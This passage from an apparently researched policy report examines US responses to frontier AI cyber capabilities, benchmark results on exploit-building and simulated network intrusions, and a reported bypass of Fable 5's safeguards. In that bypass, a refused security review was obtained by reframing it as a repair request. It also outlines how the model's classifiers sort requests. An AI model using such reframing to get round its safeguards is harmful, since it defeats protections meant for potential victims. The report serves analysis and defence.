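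A White House official told Axios that the Pentagon fight was completely unrelated to the order and that "our hands were tied", and Sacks had also rejected the link. A week after the order, the president said that he did not see Anthropic as a security threat and that it had "behaved very responsibly", according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn't See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026). His remarks do not sound like a vendetta, but they also contradict the senior official who had accused the company of recklessness.

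Warner said the administration had made "no secret of its hostility toward Anthropic", which he said raised serious questions about whether security concerns were driving the decision. He belongs to the opposing party and had criticised the government's treatment of the company since February (*Warner Condemns Pentagon Pressure Campaign*, 2026). But he does not oppose export controls in general, and in the same June statement he accused the administration of weakening them. Senator Angus King, an independent who sits with the Democrats, told reporters he was "a little skeptical" for the same reason, according to CyberScoop's *Lawmakers leery about Trump administration's Anthropic order*. Dean Ball, an AI policy expert who had served briefly in the Trump administration, could not tell whether he was watching "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery", Nolan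 reports.

Ball's uncertainty seems right. Officials resented the company, and one told Axios "They screwed us" within days of the order. But that doesn't show they would have spared another developer in the same position, and by their own account no other developer had a model of that level on the market in June. The argument that the procedure was unequal is much stronger because it doesn't depend on motive. Officials imposed the restriction through a letter to one company, and they had published no test that Anthropic or a competitor could have used to predict it.

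## The case for common rules instead of an order to one company

Several critics of the June order, including Warner and the four senators who joined him in August, wanted the government to control dangerous models, but through rules that apply to every developer and that developers can read in advance. In a letter published by Senator Schiff's office (2026), the senators argued that evaluating frontier models properly "requires a statutory framework" and that clear standards would still let the government "act quickly when genuine risks arise". One of them, Kirsten Gillibrand, asked for "clear rules, not constantly changing dictates" in a statement from her office.

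Supporters of common rules want something like restaurant inspection for AI models. A city could close one restaurant because a customer complained, but if it inspects every kitchen against a published hygiene code, each owner knows what the inspector will look for, can challenge the result, and knows that the restaurant next door faces the same inspection. The inspector can still close a kitchen the same afternoon. Supporters disagree about who should inspect AI models and whether a developer may refuse.

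### Testing before release under the 2 June order

The government began setting up a common process ten days before it acted against Anthropic. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities and set a threshold for them. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides whether a model exceeds the threshold and becomes a "covered frontier model". The developer can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. This window comes before even a restricted release like that of Mythos 5, although Chatham House's summary suggests it comes only before general release.

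CAISI was already testing models before release under voluntary agreements with the major developers, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The order added the classified benchmark and the NSA's role. An earlier draft gave the government up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The president called off a signing ceremony in May, reportedly after technology executives objected, and signed a narrower version in June (SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order*, 2026).

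If this process had existed in the spring, the NSA would almost certainly have put the model behind Fable 5 and Mythos 5 above the threshold, since Anthropic considered it better than any other model at exploiting software. Officials would have had up to a month to study it and could have argued with Anthropic about the safeguards before any customer depended on them. They might still have missed Amazon's bypass, because the order's benchmark measures what a model can do and doesn't test whether its safeguards work.

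The order also has no procedure for a bypass that someone reports after release. Marcus Fowler, who runs the security company Darktrace Federal, made a related objection in SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models*, saying that security work must extend beyond testing to how organisations use AI.

The order's cybersecurity clearinghouse would not have filled this gap, because its job is to coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities, confirm them, and decide which ones to patch first. It could have handled the flaws that Fable 5 found in other people's programs, but not a weakness in Fable 5's own safeguards. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had 30 days to form the clearinghouse with volunteers from industry, and Anthropic has promised to take part.

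A developer can decline to join the process, but the order gives it no enforceable right to contest the NSA's decision. The order also did not protect Anthropic from the Commerce Department. Its licensing clause means only that the testing section does not authorise a mandatory licence, and another clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers. R Street was right that the June directive clashed with the order's voluntary approach, but the order's text did not forbid the directive.

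The senators wrote in August that "many questions of implementation remain". In October the Federation of American Scientists, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), was still proposing ways to strengthen the order.

### Anthropic's voluntary standard

Anthropic wants developers to begin with a voluntary standard and Congress to make it law later. On 30 June it offered to contribute tests and tools that the government could use on every company's models. It wrote that the resulting rules should be "codified in strong regulation and applied equally across frontier model developers".

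Until then, the developers would decide. A company that received a report like Amazon's would rate the bypass on a shared severity scale, partly by asking what it lets an attacker do that existing tools do not. For the most severe cases, Anthropic says it would start deploying countermeasures as soon as it confirmed their severity. Anthropic would probably have rated Amazon's finding low, because weaker models produced the same results in its tests. Officials would then have had a rating and the reasons for it, instead of only Amodei's assurance. But if they had thought the rating too low, they would have had nobody to appeal to. Nobody could have compelled the developer to act, so it would have had no order to appeal.

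A voluntary standard binds only the companies that accept it, for as long as they accept it. In September a coalition including Consumer Reports and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) told Senate leaders that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". It asked for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits.

Two weeks later the president announced another voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies that joined promised internal controls, outside audits and board supervision. The president called the accord "morally binding". Steinbock (2026), in *Why the Trump Cabinet Opted for Existential AI Risks*, objected that it had no effective means of enforcement.

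Voluntary terms let companies start at once and find out which tests work before legislators write them into law. But some large companies now want mandatory rules as well. In December, Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) called for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release.

### Rules set by Congress

The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July, relies on reporting and private inspectors. It would apply to any developer that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, down from 15 days in an earlier proposal. The largest would also have to retain a government-licensed verifier to judge whether their precautions reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*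 (2026), from Representative Trahan's office. Each violation could cost up to $1 million a day. The U.S. attorney general and any state attorneys general who opted in would enforce the penalties, so a company could presumably contest them in court.

Under the bill, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage (Representative Trahan's office's *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Amazon's finding fell far short of that threshold. It might still have required a report, because three of the four definitions of a critical safety incident involve no actual harm. But according to the LessWrong post, the government could act only on large events. The likely result in June would have been a report and a repair, with Fable 5 still online. The 72-hour deadline is longer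 than the whole exchange between officials and Anthropic before the shutdown.

Senators were discussing stronger powers in September. One idea was to let the Commerce Secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the negotiators also wanted a power to block unsafe models. With these powers, Lutnick could still have acted against Fable 5, but the argument would have been about whether Anthropic's precautions were reasonable. Anthropic could have offered its testing records as evidence, and OpenAI would have had to meet the same standard.

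Others want the government to approve a model before anyone can sell it. Senator Josh Hawley backed a 2025 bill for an Energy Department programme that would evaluate models with adversarial testing and outside evaluators, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) argued for mandatory vetting to decide whether a frontier model is safe to release.

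### The hazard levels in the November framework

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, which circulated in Congress in November 2026, borrows its method from nuclear safety. The Energy Department sorts nuclear facilities into hazard categories, each with its own safeguards. Under the framework, the federal agencies responsible for standards, energy, defence, intelligence and health would have six months to publish similar levels for AI, covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Federal examiners would work inside the companies that build the most advanced models, with full access to the models and facilities.

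The document is unsigned, and nobody has publicly established who wrote it. The best clue is its similarity to remarks by Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat who also signed the August letter. *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026) reports that on 25 November Kelly compared AI with nuclear weapons and called for "independent examiners in these companies". The framework uses the same comparison and term. This suggests a connection with Kelly, but he could have been repeating someone else's proposal.

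In June, an examiner at Anthropic could have rerun Amazon's prompts on the day the report arrived and tried the technique on harder targets. The government would then have had its own evidence about how far the bypass reached. But the framework sets no deadline for a decision, provides no route of appeal, and does not specify whether an examiner could stop a release. Its proposed penalties, for knowingly hiding serious risks or recklessly ignoring warnings, cover AI for high-risk military and intelligence missions. They would hardly have applied to a consumer product whose maker disputed that there was a serious risk.

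### Slowness and capture

Any hazard scale needs reliable tests, and many of them do not exist yet. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) raised this objection to OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, which depends on new evaluation methods and certified assessors that the institute thinks will take years to put in place. The November framework's six months therefore look optimistic. A model's danger is also harder to measure than nuclear material, which an inspector can weigh, because it depends on the model's safeguards, its users and what competing models already offer, all of which can change within months.

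Congress and the agencies might need years to agree on a scale for judging bypasses. Once they have one, an examiner already inside the company could check a reported bypass in hours. Until then, a government that wants to act quickly still needs some emergency power.

Critics also worry about capture, in which regulated companies gain control over how officials write or enforce the rules. Developers know the most about their own models, so regulators need their help. Microsoft asks governments to build on the industry's existing practices but keep authority over the requirements. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of state and foreign rules, found that modest state bills modelled on industry practice had become law while stricter ones had stalled. In a piece published by his office, Senator Kelly blamed similar pressure for the president's retreat from the May draft,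 saying the president had given in to "powerful billionaires".

The FRONTIER Act is open to this objection because developers would hire the verifiers who assess them, much as companies hire their own auditors. The bill would require the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, to report each year on whether the verifiers remain independent (*Congress Moves at Tech Pace*). In an August blueprint, ARI (2026) proposed starting with government examiners and adding private verifiers only once the market for them is strong enough to resist capture. That seems safer, but the government would have to recruit enough specialists to do the work itself.

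A dispute over state laws makes agreement harder. The September Senate draft would override them. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that a federal law must override state laws to avoid a costly patchwork. ARI's coalition wants states to remain free to go further.

Congress had not enacted any of these proposals by early December. In October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, had outlined her own plan, with mandatory standards and continuous independent testing (Stiffler, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*). By late November Senate Democrats were debating how to set rules quickly in the next Congress (Associated Press, 2026, *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*). Senator Brian Schatz called it "absolutely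 indefensible" to put the matter off until next year, Mills reported.

### Controls on weights and computing power

None of these rules would do much about a model that people can download and run. A developer that hosts a model can add a classifier or close an account, but it loses that control once it publishes the weights. American examiners may also be unable to examine a foreign developer. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still help, but only at the right chokepoints, where a government can still block something.

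One common rule could require developers to get a licence before they publish a model's weights or send unpublished weights abroad. The government could base its decision on tests of the model. The developer would still hold the only copies, so there would be time to run the tests and to hear an appeal, if the law provided for one. Refusing a licence once others had copies would achieve little. This rule would not have settled the June dispute, because Anthropic never released the weights of Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Amazon's researchers bypassed the safeguards of a model that Anthropic was hosting.

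A government could also regulate computing power, since developers need large numbers of advanced chips to train new models. It could require a licence to export such chips or to rent out time on them, and decide each application based on who the customer is and how much computing power it would get. A dispute over a licence would therefore involve a chip supplier or data centre, and no developer would have to prove that its safeguards work.

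Limits on computing power could delay future competitors to American models, but they don't affect weights that people have already downloaded. An attacker can keep using those weights no matter how long the next release takes.

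## What the models can do, from finding flaws to breaking into networks

Whether a government writes to one company or sets rules for all of them, someone has to judge how much a model would help an attacker. A single score for "hacking ability" isn't enough, because an attack consists of several tasks that need different skills, and a model can do very well at one and fail at the next. Amazon's report was mostly about the early tasks, while Anthropic's warnings about Mythos were mostly about the later ones.

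### The stages of an attack

The online shop's invoice flaw was easy to exploit, because anyone who noticed it could use it at once. Most flaws take much more work. For example, a company's staff might open photographs with a program that mishandles certain damaged files.

An attacker first has to find that mistake. This takes someone who reads the programming language fluently, knows common programming errors, and has patience, because a large program can have millions of lines, nearly all of them sound.

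A suspicious line may be harmless, for instance because another part of the program checks every photograph first. To confirm the flaw, the attacker has to work out how the parts fit together and whether a file from outside can reach the faulty line. People who are good at spotting bad code can easily get this wrong and report flaws that aren't there.

The next step is a proof of concept, in this case a photograph that makes the program crash. Making one requires a working copy of the program and some skill in testing. The crash itself does little harm, because the user can reopen the program. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) points out that a proof of concept shows only that someone can reach or reproduce the bug, not that an attacker could do harm with it.

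An exploit has to make the program fail in a way that carries out the attacker's instructions instead of stopping the program. Operating systems and browsers have several layers of protection against this, and few people know them well enough to get past them. Some flaws never lead to a working exploit. Exploits also need to be reliable, because attackers may get only one attempt. An exploit that works one time in five will probably crash the target first and alert its owner.

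An attacker often needs more than one exploit to take control of a computer. Browsers run web pages in a sandbox, a sealed compartment that keeps a hostile page away from the rest of the computer. An attacker who takes over the page needs another flaw to get out of the sandbox, and perhaps one more to control the machine. These exploits have to work as a chain, with each one leaving the computer in the state that the next one requires. Building the chain takes expert knowledge of several systems, which one person rarely has.

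Even then the attacker controls only one employee's computer, while the customer list or the research files are on another machine, open only to accounts with more rights. The attacker has to learn how the network is laid out, obtain those rights and reach the files, preferably without anyone noticing. This work draws more on a system administrator's knowledge than on a programmer's, and it may not require any new flaw if someone has left a password where an intruder can read it. Someone can therefore be good at writing exploits and bad at moving through a network, or the reverse.

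Attackers can also skip the search for flaws. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) explains that much of the real-world harm comes from flaws that are already public. Many users are slow to install the fix, and the fix shows attackers where the flaw was.

### Building exploits from known flaws

Anthropic's April results for Mythos Preview show that a model can be much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. An earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found a set of vulnerabilities in the part of the Firefox browser that runs the code in web pages. The next version of Firefox fixed all of them. Opus 4.6 managed to turn them into exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. In a repeat of the experiment, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits and made partial progress on 29 more.

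Both models started from the same flaws, so the difference cannot be due to one model being better at finding them. Opus 4.6 could find the flaws but could hardly exploit them.

In that experiment, Anthropic tested its own product on flaws that its own model had found. Academic researchers have since built harder public benchmarks, and Cheng and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, reported Mythos Preview's results in May.

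One of these, ExploitBench, comes from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd. It uses 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs web-page code in Chrome and many other programs. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it, and has to build an exploit. Software then scores the model's progress on a scale from triggering the flaw to running arbitrary code within the engine. V8's own sandbox is one of the obstacles. Anthropic ran the tests of the Claude models itself and gave the transcripts to the researchers, who verified the results.

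Every model could trigger the flaws, but only Opus 4.6 and later models made progress towards an exploit. Mythos Preview was the only model that could reliably escape the sandbox, and it reached the top of the scale on 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model reached the top with the standard setup, although one did on two flaws with the help of proprietary software.

For one flaw, Mythos Preview built an exploit that worked almost every time, while the publicly known exploits worked only some of the time. Seunghyun Lee, who helped build the benchmark, had discussed the same approach with another expert, but they had dismissed it as too complex.

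ExploitGym, a collaboration between three American universities and a German research institute, covers more software, with 898 repaired flaws from open-source projects, V8 and the core of the Linux operating system. The researchers give each model the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. Cheng and colleagues report that in two-hour tests, Mythos Preview built a working exploit for the intended flaw in 157 cases, about 17%, compared with 15 cases for Opus 4.6. Including exploits that used a different flaw raises the totals to 226 and 36. Mythos Preview failed at most of the tasks even though the researchers had turned off the targets' optional protections.

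Neither benchmark tests whether a model can find a flaw, because the researchers supply the flaw. Anthropic's own SCONE-bench does test this, on smart contracts, which are small programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. Anthropic chose 12 contracts that thieves had exploited since the start of 2026, so that no model could have learned about the thefts in training. In simulation, Mythos Preview broke all 12 and took $35 million, $15 million more than the next-best model. Breaking such a contract gives an attacker the money without having to escape a sandbox or cross a network, so this result is weak evidence of how a model would perform in the later stages of an attack on a company.

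All these figures are for Mythos Preview. Anthropic says that model's successor, which is behind Mythos 5 and Fable 5, is even better. If that is right, the figures understate what the model in the June dispute could do without its safeguards.

### Did cheaper models find the same flaws?

The security company AISLE soon disputed how exceptional Mythos Preview was. Anthropic had showcased a 17-year-old flaw the model had found in FreeBSD, an operating system that many servers run. AISLE gave the relevant code to eight other models, and all eight detected the flaw, according to AISLE's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. One of them uses only 3.6 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) at a time and costs 11 cents for roughly 750,000 words of text. Another small model, which anyone can download, worked out the core of a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, a related system. The models'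 ranking changed completely from task to task, and AISLE concluded that no single model is best at security work.

Many sceptics cited these results, but AISLE had given the models a lot of help. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that AISLE gave the models hints and told them which parts of the code to look at and what kind of vulnerability to look for. Mythos Preview had found the flaw without being shown the faulty passage. One reader in the online discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared AISLE's test to telling a needle from a single straw, when the hard part is finding the needle in a haystack.

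The same discussion raised the problem of false alarms. By one reader's count, AISLE's models recognised the flaw in 18 of 18 trials, but in 12 of 18 they also reported a flaw where there was none. A model that flags nearly everything will rarely miss a flaw, but at that rate a scan of 1,000 sound pieces of code would produce about 667 false alarms, and someone would have to check them all to find one real flaw.

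AISLE responded with another test and released nano-analyzer, a free program that runs a model over an entire codebase, so nobody has to pick out the suspicious passage first. AISLE's *System Over Model* reports that models as small as the one in the first test again detected the FreeBSD flaw in repeated runs. The scans also found new bugs, which FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed.

The blogger clearbluejar, an outsider, had more trouble. In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar ran nano-analyzer with two open-weight models on the about 50 files in one FreeBSD subsystem. Both models seemed to miss the flaw at first, but clearbluejar reconsidered that verdict after running them again. Limiting the search to the right subsystem was also a hint, since someone who did not know where the flaw was would have to search the rest of FreeBSD too.

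AISLE builds AI systems for finding and repairing flaws, so it has an interest in showing that the system around a model matters more than the model. Its evidence about finding flaws is still fairly strong, and it fits the ExploitBench result that every model could trigger the flaws it was given. But AISLE's main results concern detection, while the large gap between Mythos Preview and older models was in building exploits. Recognising a flaw doesn't show that a cheap model can exploit it. Most of what Amazon's researchers got from Fable 5 was also flaw-finding, which makes it less surprising that other models could reproduce it.

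Software around the model can make a difference at later stages too. Booz Allen, an American defence contractor, had 18 models try to break into a live network, and only Claude Mythos finished. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a cheap harness, a program that organises a model's work, then closed the gap. If other testers get the same result, a ranking of models without a harness will underestimate what an attacker can do with a weaker model and good engineering.

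### The UK's simulated networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published the most detailed tests of whole attacks. It has long used capture-the-flag puzzles, in which a model has to break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that no model could solve the expert-level puzzles before April 2025, and that Mythos Preview solved 73% of them a year later. But each puzzle tests only one specific skill, so AISI also builds cyber ranges, simulated networks where a model has to carry out an attack from start to finish.

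| Range | Model | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview (April) | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview (newer version) | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview (April) | none |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview (newer version) | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

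The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network, from reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps. It averaged 22 steps over ten attempts, while Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16.

In an attack with many steps, a small difference in a model's skill can greatly change how often it succeeds. If a model succeeded at each of 32 steps 96% of the time and could not retry, it would finish about 27% of its attempts. At 99% per step, it would finish about 72%. Real models can retry, so these numbers are only an illustration.

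GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish the range, again with no active defences in place. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI thinks such abilities increasingly emerge as a by-product of models generally getting better at programming and working independently. If so, a developer could build a model that is good at attacks without intending to.

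Cooling Tower simulates a network with industrial equipment. Mythos Preview failed it in April, but AISI noted that the model got stuck in the office part of the network, so the failure showed little about its skill with industrial systems. About a month later, a newer version of the same model completed both ranges. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* gives the numbers of attempts.

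By then the older ranges were becoming too easy to distinguish between the best models, and AISI spent five months building a much harder one. Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. It has separate domains for offices, network management and research. Internal traffic is encrypted or signed, administrators have a dedicated computer, and individual machines have automated protection. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. AISI's earlier ranges contained a deliberate route in, but AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that this one has none, so a model has to find a weakness that the designers did not know about.

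The models started on a computer connected to the network but had no account on that network. AISI told them only their goal, gaining administrator control of the research domain. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while its older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

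The models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen models do this in its earlier ranges. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

Several features of the test made the attack easier than AISI intended or than a real one would be. AISI had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what an ordinary user could get from the models. An error in the router's setup let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. One of Windows' stronger protections was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked the security updates released since September. No security staff were watching, and no person or AI system responded to the intrusion.

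The network was also small and had no cloud services, which AISI notes most organisations now rely on. But AISI expects that a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guiding the model could improve the results. It did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, although many criminals would probably use them this way.

The router error mainly weakens the claim that the models broke into a hardened network, because it removed an obstacle the designers had meant to include. It does not explain why GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same network, so the comparison between the models is stronger evidence than the success rate alone.

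### How OpenAI decides that a model is "Critical"

Developers use such results to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. They typically describe a dangerous ability in advance, test each new model for it, and commit to extra precautions if the model has it. OpenAI does this in its Preparedness Framework, where "Critical" is a threshold for cyber capability.

Under OpenAI's definition, a model can reach the threshold in two ways. It can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems in the real world and build working exploits for them, at every level of severity, without human help. Or it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal. This definition does not compare the model with its competitors, whereas in June a US official described the dangerous level as the one Mythos had reached.

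In August, while still testing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model was Critical. It gave the model that rating in September and so had to add safeguards before release. According to SecurityWeek, the evidence included a perfect score on ExploitBench, where Mythos Preview had reached the top level on about half of the flaws four months earlier. GPT-6 Astra also found two previously unknown vulnerabilities during another test, escaped a browser's sandbox to run commands on the computer underneath, and separately combined several flaws to take full control of a hardened operating system.

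The model's perfect score on ExploitBench overstates how well it exploits new flaws. It scored 39% on a version that OpenAI built from flaws of the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, and 42.4% on ExploitGym. Older flaws may be easier because people have written more about them, and a model could have learned some of that in training. A benchmark on which a model scores 100% also can't show how much better the next model is.

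*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside security company Irregular, compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol on FrontierCyber, a benchmark in which models have to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Astra's success rate was 63% on the easy challenges, 30% on the medium ones and 39% on the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, Elite.

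AISI said its results on Zero Energy support OpenAI's rating of both Astra models. The results fit the second half of the definition well, since the models received only a goal and worked out new methods of attack. The first half requires success against many critical real-world systems, and the evidence for it is weaker. GPT-6 Astra's results on Irregular's Elite challenges suggest that some targets were still beyond it. The definition also doesn't specify how many systems count as "many" or how well protected a "hardened" target has to be, so OpenAI decides both when it rates its own models. In this case, it chose the rating that imposed more work on it.

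Customers may not be able to use everything a model rated Critical can do. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra declined 91.5% of attempts to bypass its cyber safeguards, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in twelve attempts on Astra got through. These rates don't measure how useful the answers were to an attacker, which was also the main question about Amazon's bypass of Fable 5.

### Real networks with people defending them

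The simulations have no human defenders. On a real network, a security team can disconnect a suspicious computer, cancel a stolen password or call in outside help during an attack. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed more than 15 hours to get through Zero Energy, which would give an alert team time to respond. AISI's April tests also had no penalty for setting off alarms, and AISI wrote then that it could not say for sure whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. Zero Energy is a better test of technical protections, but it does not show how well a model would do against human defenders.

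Real companies are also easier targets in some ways than Zero Energy, which had no employees who make mistakes and no forgotten old systems. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations over the summer of 2026. Most of them got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords or other credentials, which doesn't require building an exploit.

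Attacks outside the laboratory changed more slowly than the test scores. By late September software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates for months, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. In November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers used software originally written for authorised security testing, with cheap open models or access bought from illegal resellers. Attackers reportedly used one such tool to break into the European Commission's systems in October.

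The NCSC saw no new kinds of weakness in these attacks and thought ordinary good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. The tools still helped attackers because they worked faster and searched more thoroughly than people, and cost little to run. They can now find an exposed key in minutes, where it might once have gone unnoticed for years.

These attacks relied on speed and persistence against badly protected systems, and very little on the exploit-building that distinguished Mythos Preview in the tests, so taking one advanced model off the market would have done little to stop them. They are weak evidence of what a capable attacker could do with a model like Mythos 5 or GPT-6.2 Astra without its safeguards, because the attackers the NCSC described were mostly using cheaper tools. Those tools are easy to detect, but the NCSC warned that future versions might be stealthier.

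## Whether the reported bypass was a security failure or defensive work

According to public accounts, Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to find flaws in code that it had first refused to review. Whether this was a safeguard failure depends on what Anthropic had built the safeguards to stop, because any model that helps programmers has to find mistakes in code, and some of those mistakes are security flaws.

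### How the safeguards sort requests

Anthropic checks Fable 5's conversations in two stages, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which covers the models' tests and risks. A probe, a small program that reads the model's internal calculations as it works, screens all traffic. It passes anything suspicious to a second AI model that Anthropic trained on examples of harmful conversations, and the system uses both results to decide whether to block.

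After Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic published the four categories that these classifiers are supposed to tell apart.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware; sabotaging a power or water system | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Developing an exploit; moving from one computer to others on a network | Block until Anthropic can better control who gets access |
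| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems; finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Repairing a flaw that someone has already identified; analysing security logs | Allow |

Prohibited work helps attackers far more than defenders. High-risk work is routine for penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their own systems. Anthropic says the legitimate cases differ from the harmful ones in who does the work and what authorisation they have.

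Anthropic counts a search for a flaw as high-risk if other widely available models cannot easily find that flaw, and as low-risk otherwise. Repairing a simple flaw counts as benign. The line between high and low risk is difficult for a classifier to draw, because nobody knows how hard a flaw is to find until someone has found it. Even a classifier that reads the model's answer would have to judge whether a competitor's model could have produced it.

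Anthropic handles such doubts with the safety margin described earlier, blocking many requests that are probably harmless. Many British shops similarly ask anyone who looks under 25 for proof of age before selling alcohol, although the legal age is 18. They accept bothering some adults so that a cashier who misjudges an age by a few years still won't sell to a child. Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than for any earlier model.

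A minor bypass gives the user something Anthropic blocks out of caution, or at worst something ambiguous. It is like a cashier selling beer to a 22-year-old without asking for proof of age, which breaks the shop's rule even though the customer is old enough to buy it. A narrow harmful bypass unlocks one specific behaviour that Anthropic considers dangerous, as when a 16-year-old finds a way to buy one kind of drink. A universal bypass would be like a way for anyone to buy anything. Anthropic's launch post defined it as a method that lets someone use the model "as if its safeguards were not present".

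### What is public about Amazon's report

Fable 5 refused to review code for security issues but complied when the researchers asked it to repair the code, according to Moussouris's post for Luta Security. Some of the code came from open-source programs with published flaws, and some was new code in which the researchers had planted flaws. They gave the same tasks to Mythos and Opus. Then, in several steps and partly by hand, they turned the output into scripts that test the repairs.

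The planted flaws make the test more informative because a model may identify a published flaw from its training data, but it can find a newly planted one only by examining the code. However, the researchers could have planted ones that were easy to find. In its first statement, Anthropic described the flaws it had seen as "relatively simple" and already known, and did not mention any planted ones.

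In its later account, Anthropic added the one case in which Fable 5 wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic gave the same task to at least eight other models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, and all of them could produce the same demonstration. This suggests that the code was simple, although the comparison comes from the company whose product was in dispute.

Moussouris mentions test scripts but no exploit, though the two accounts may describe the same thing. To check a repair, a programmer usually writes a test that tries to trigger the flaw and confirms that nothing happens. For the online shop, the test would request a stranger's invoice and confirm that the shop refuses. The same test would fetch the invoice from the unrepaired shop, which makes the test a proof of concept.

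The accounts differ on how much of the work the model did. Moussouris writes that the researchers produced the scripts through a manual process, while Anthropic says the model produced the demonstration. Neither has published the code, so outsiders cannot tell whether the code was a simple test or something an attacker could use.

Amazon's report is separate from another claim that circulated that week. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that an AI hacker announced a bypass soon after the launch, and that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak. According to CyberScoop, reports from both Amazon and another researcher had alarmed the administration.

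### Three descriptions of the same finding

Moussouris denies there was a bypass. She argues that the prompts worked because they were defensive requests, and that a model must be able to repair a flaw, explain why the repair matters and test it.

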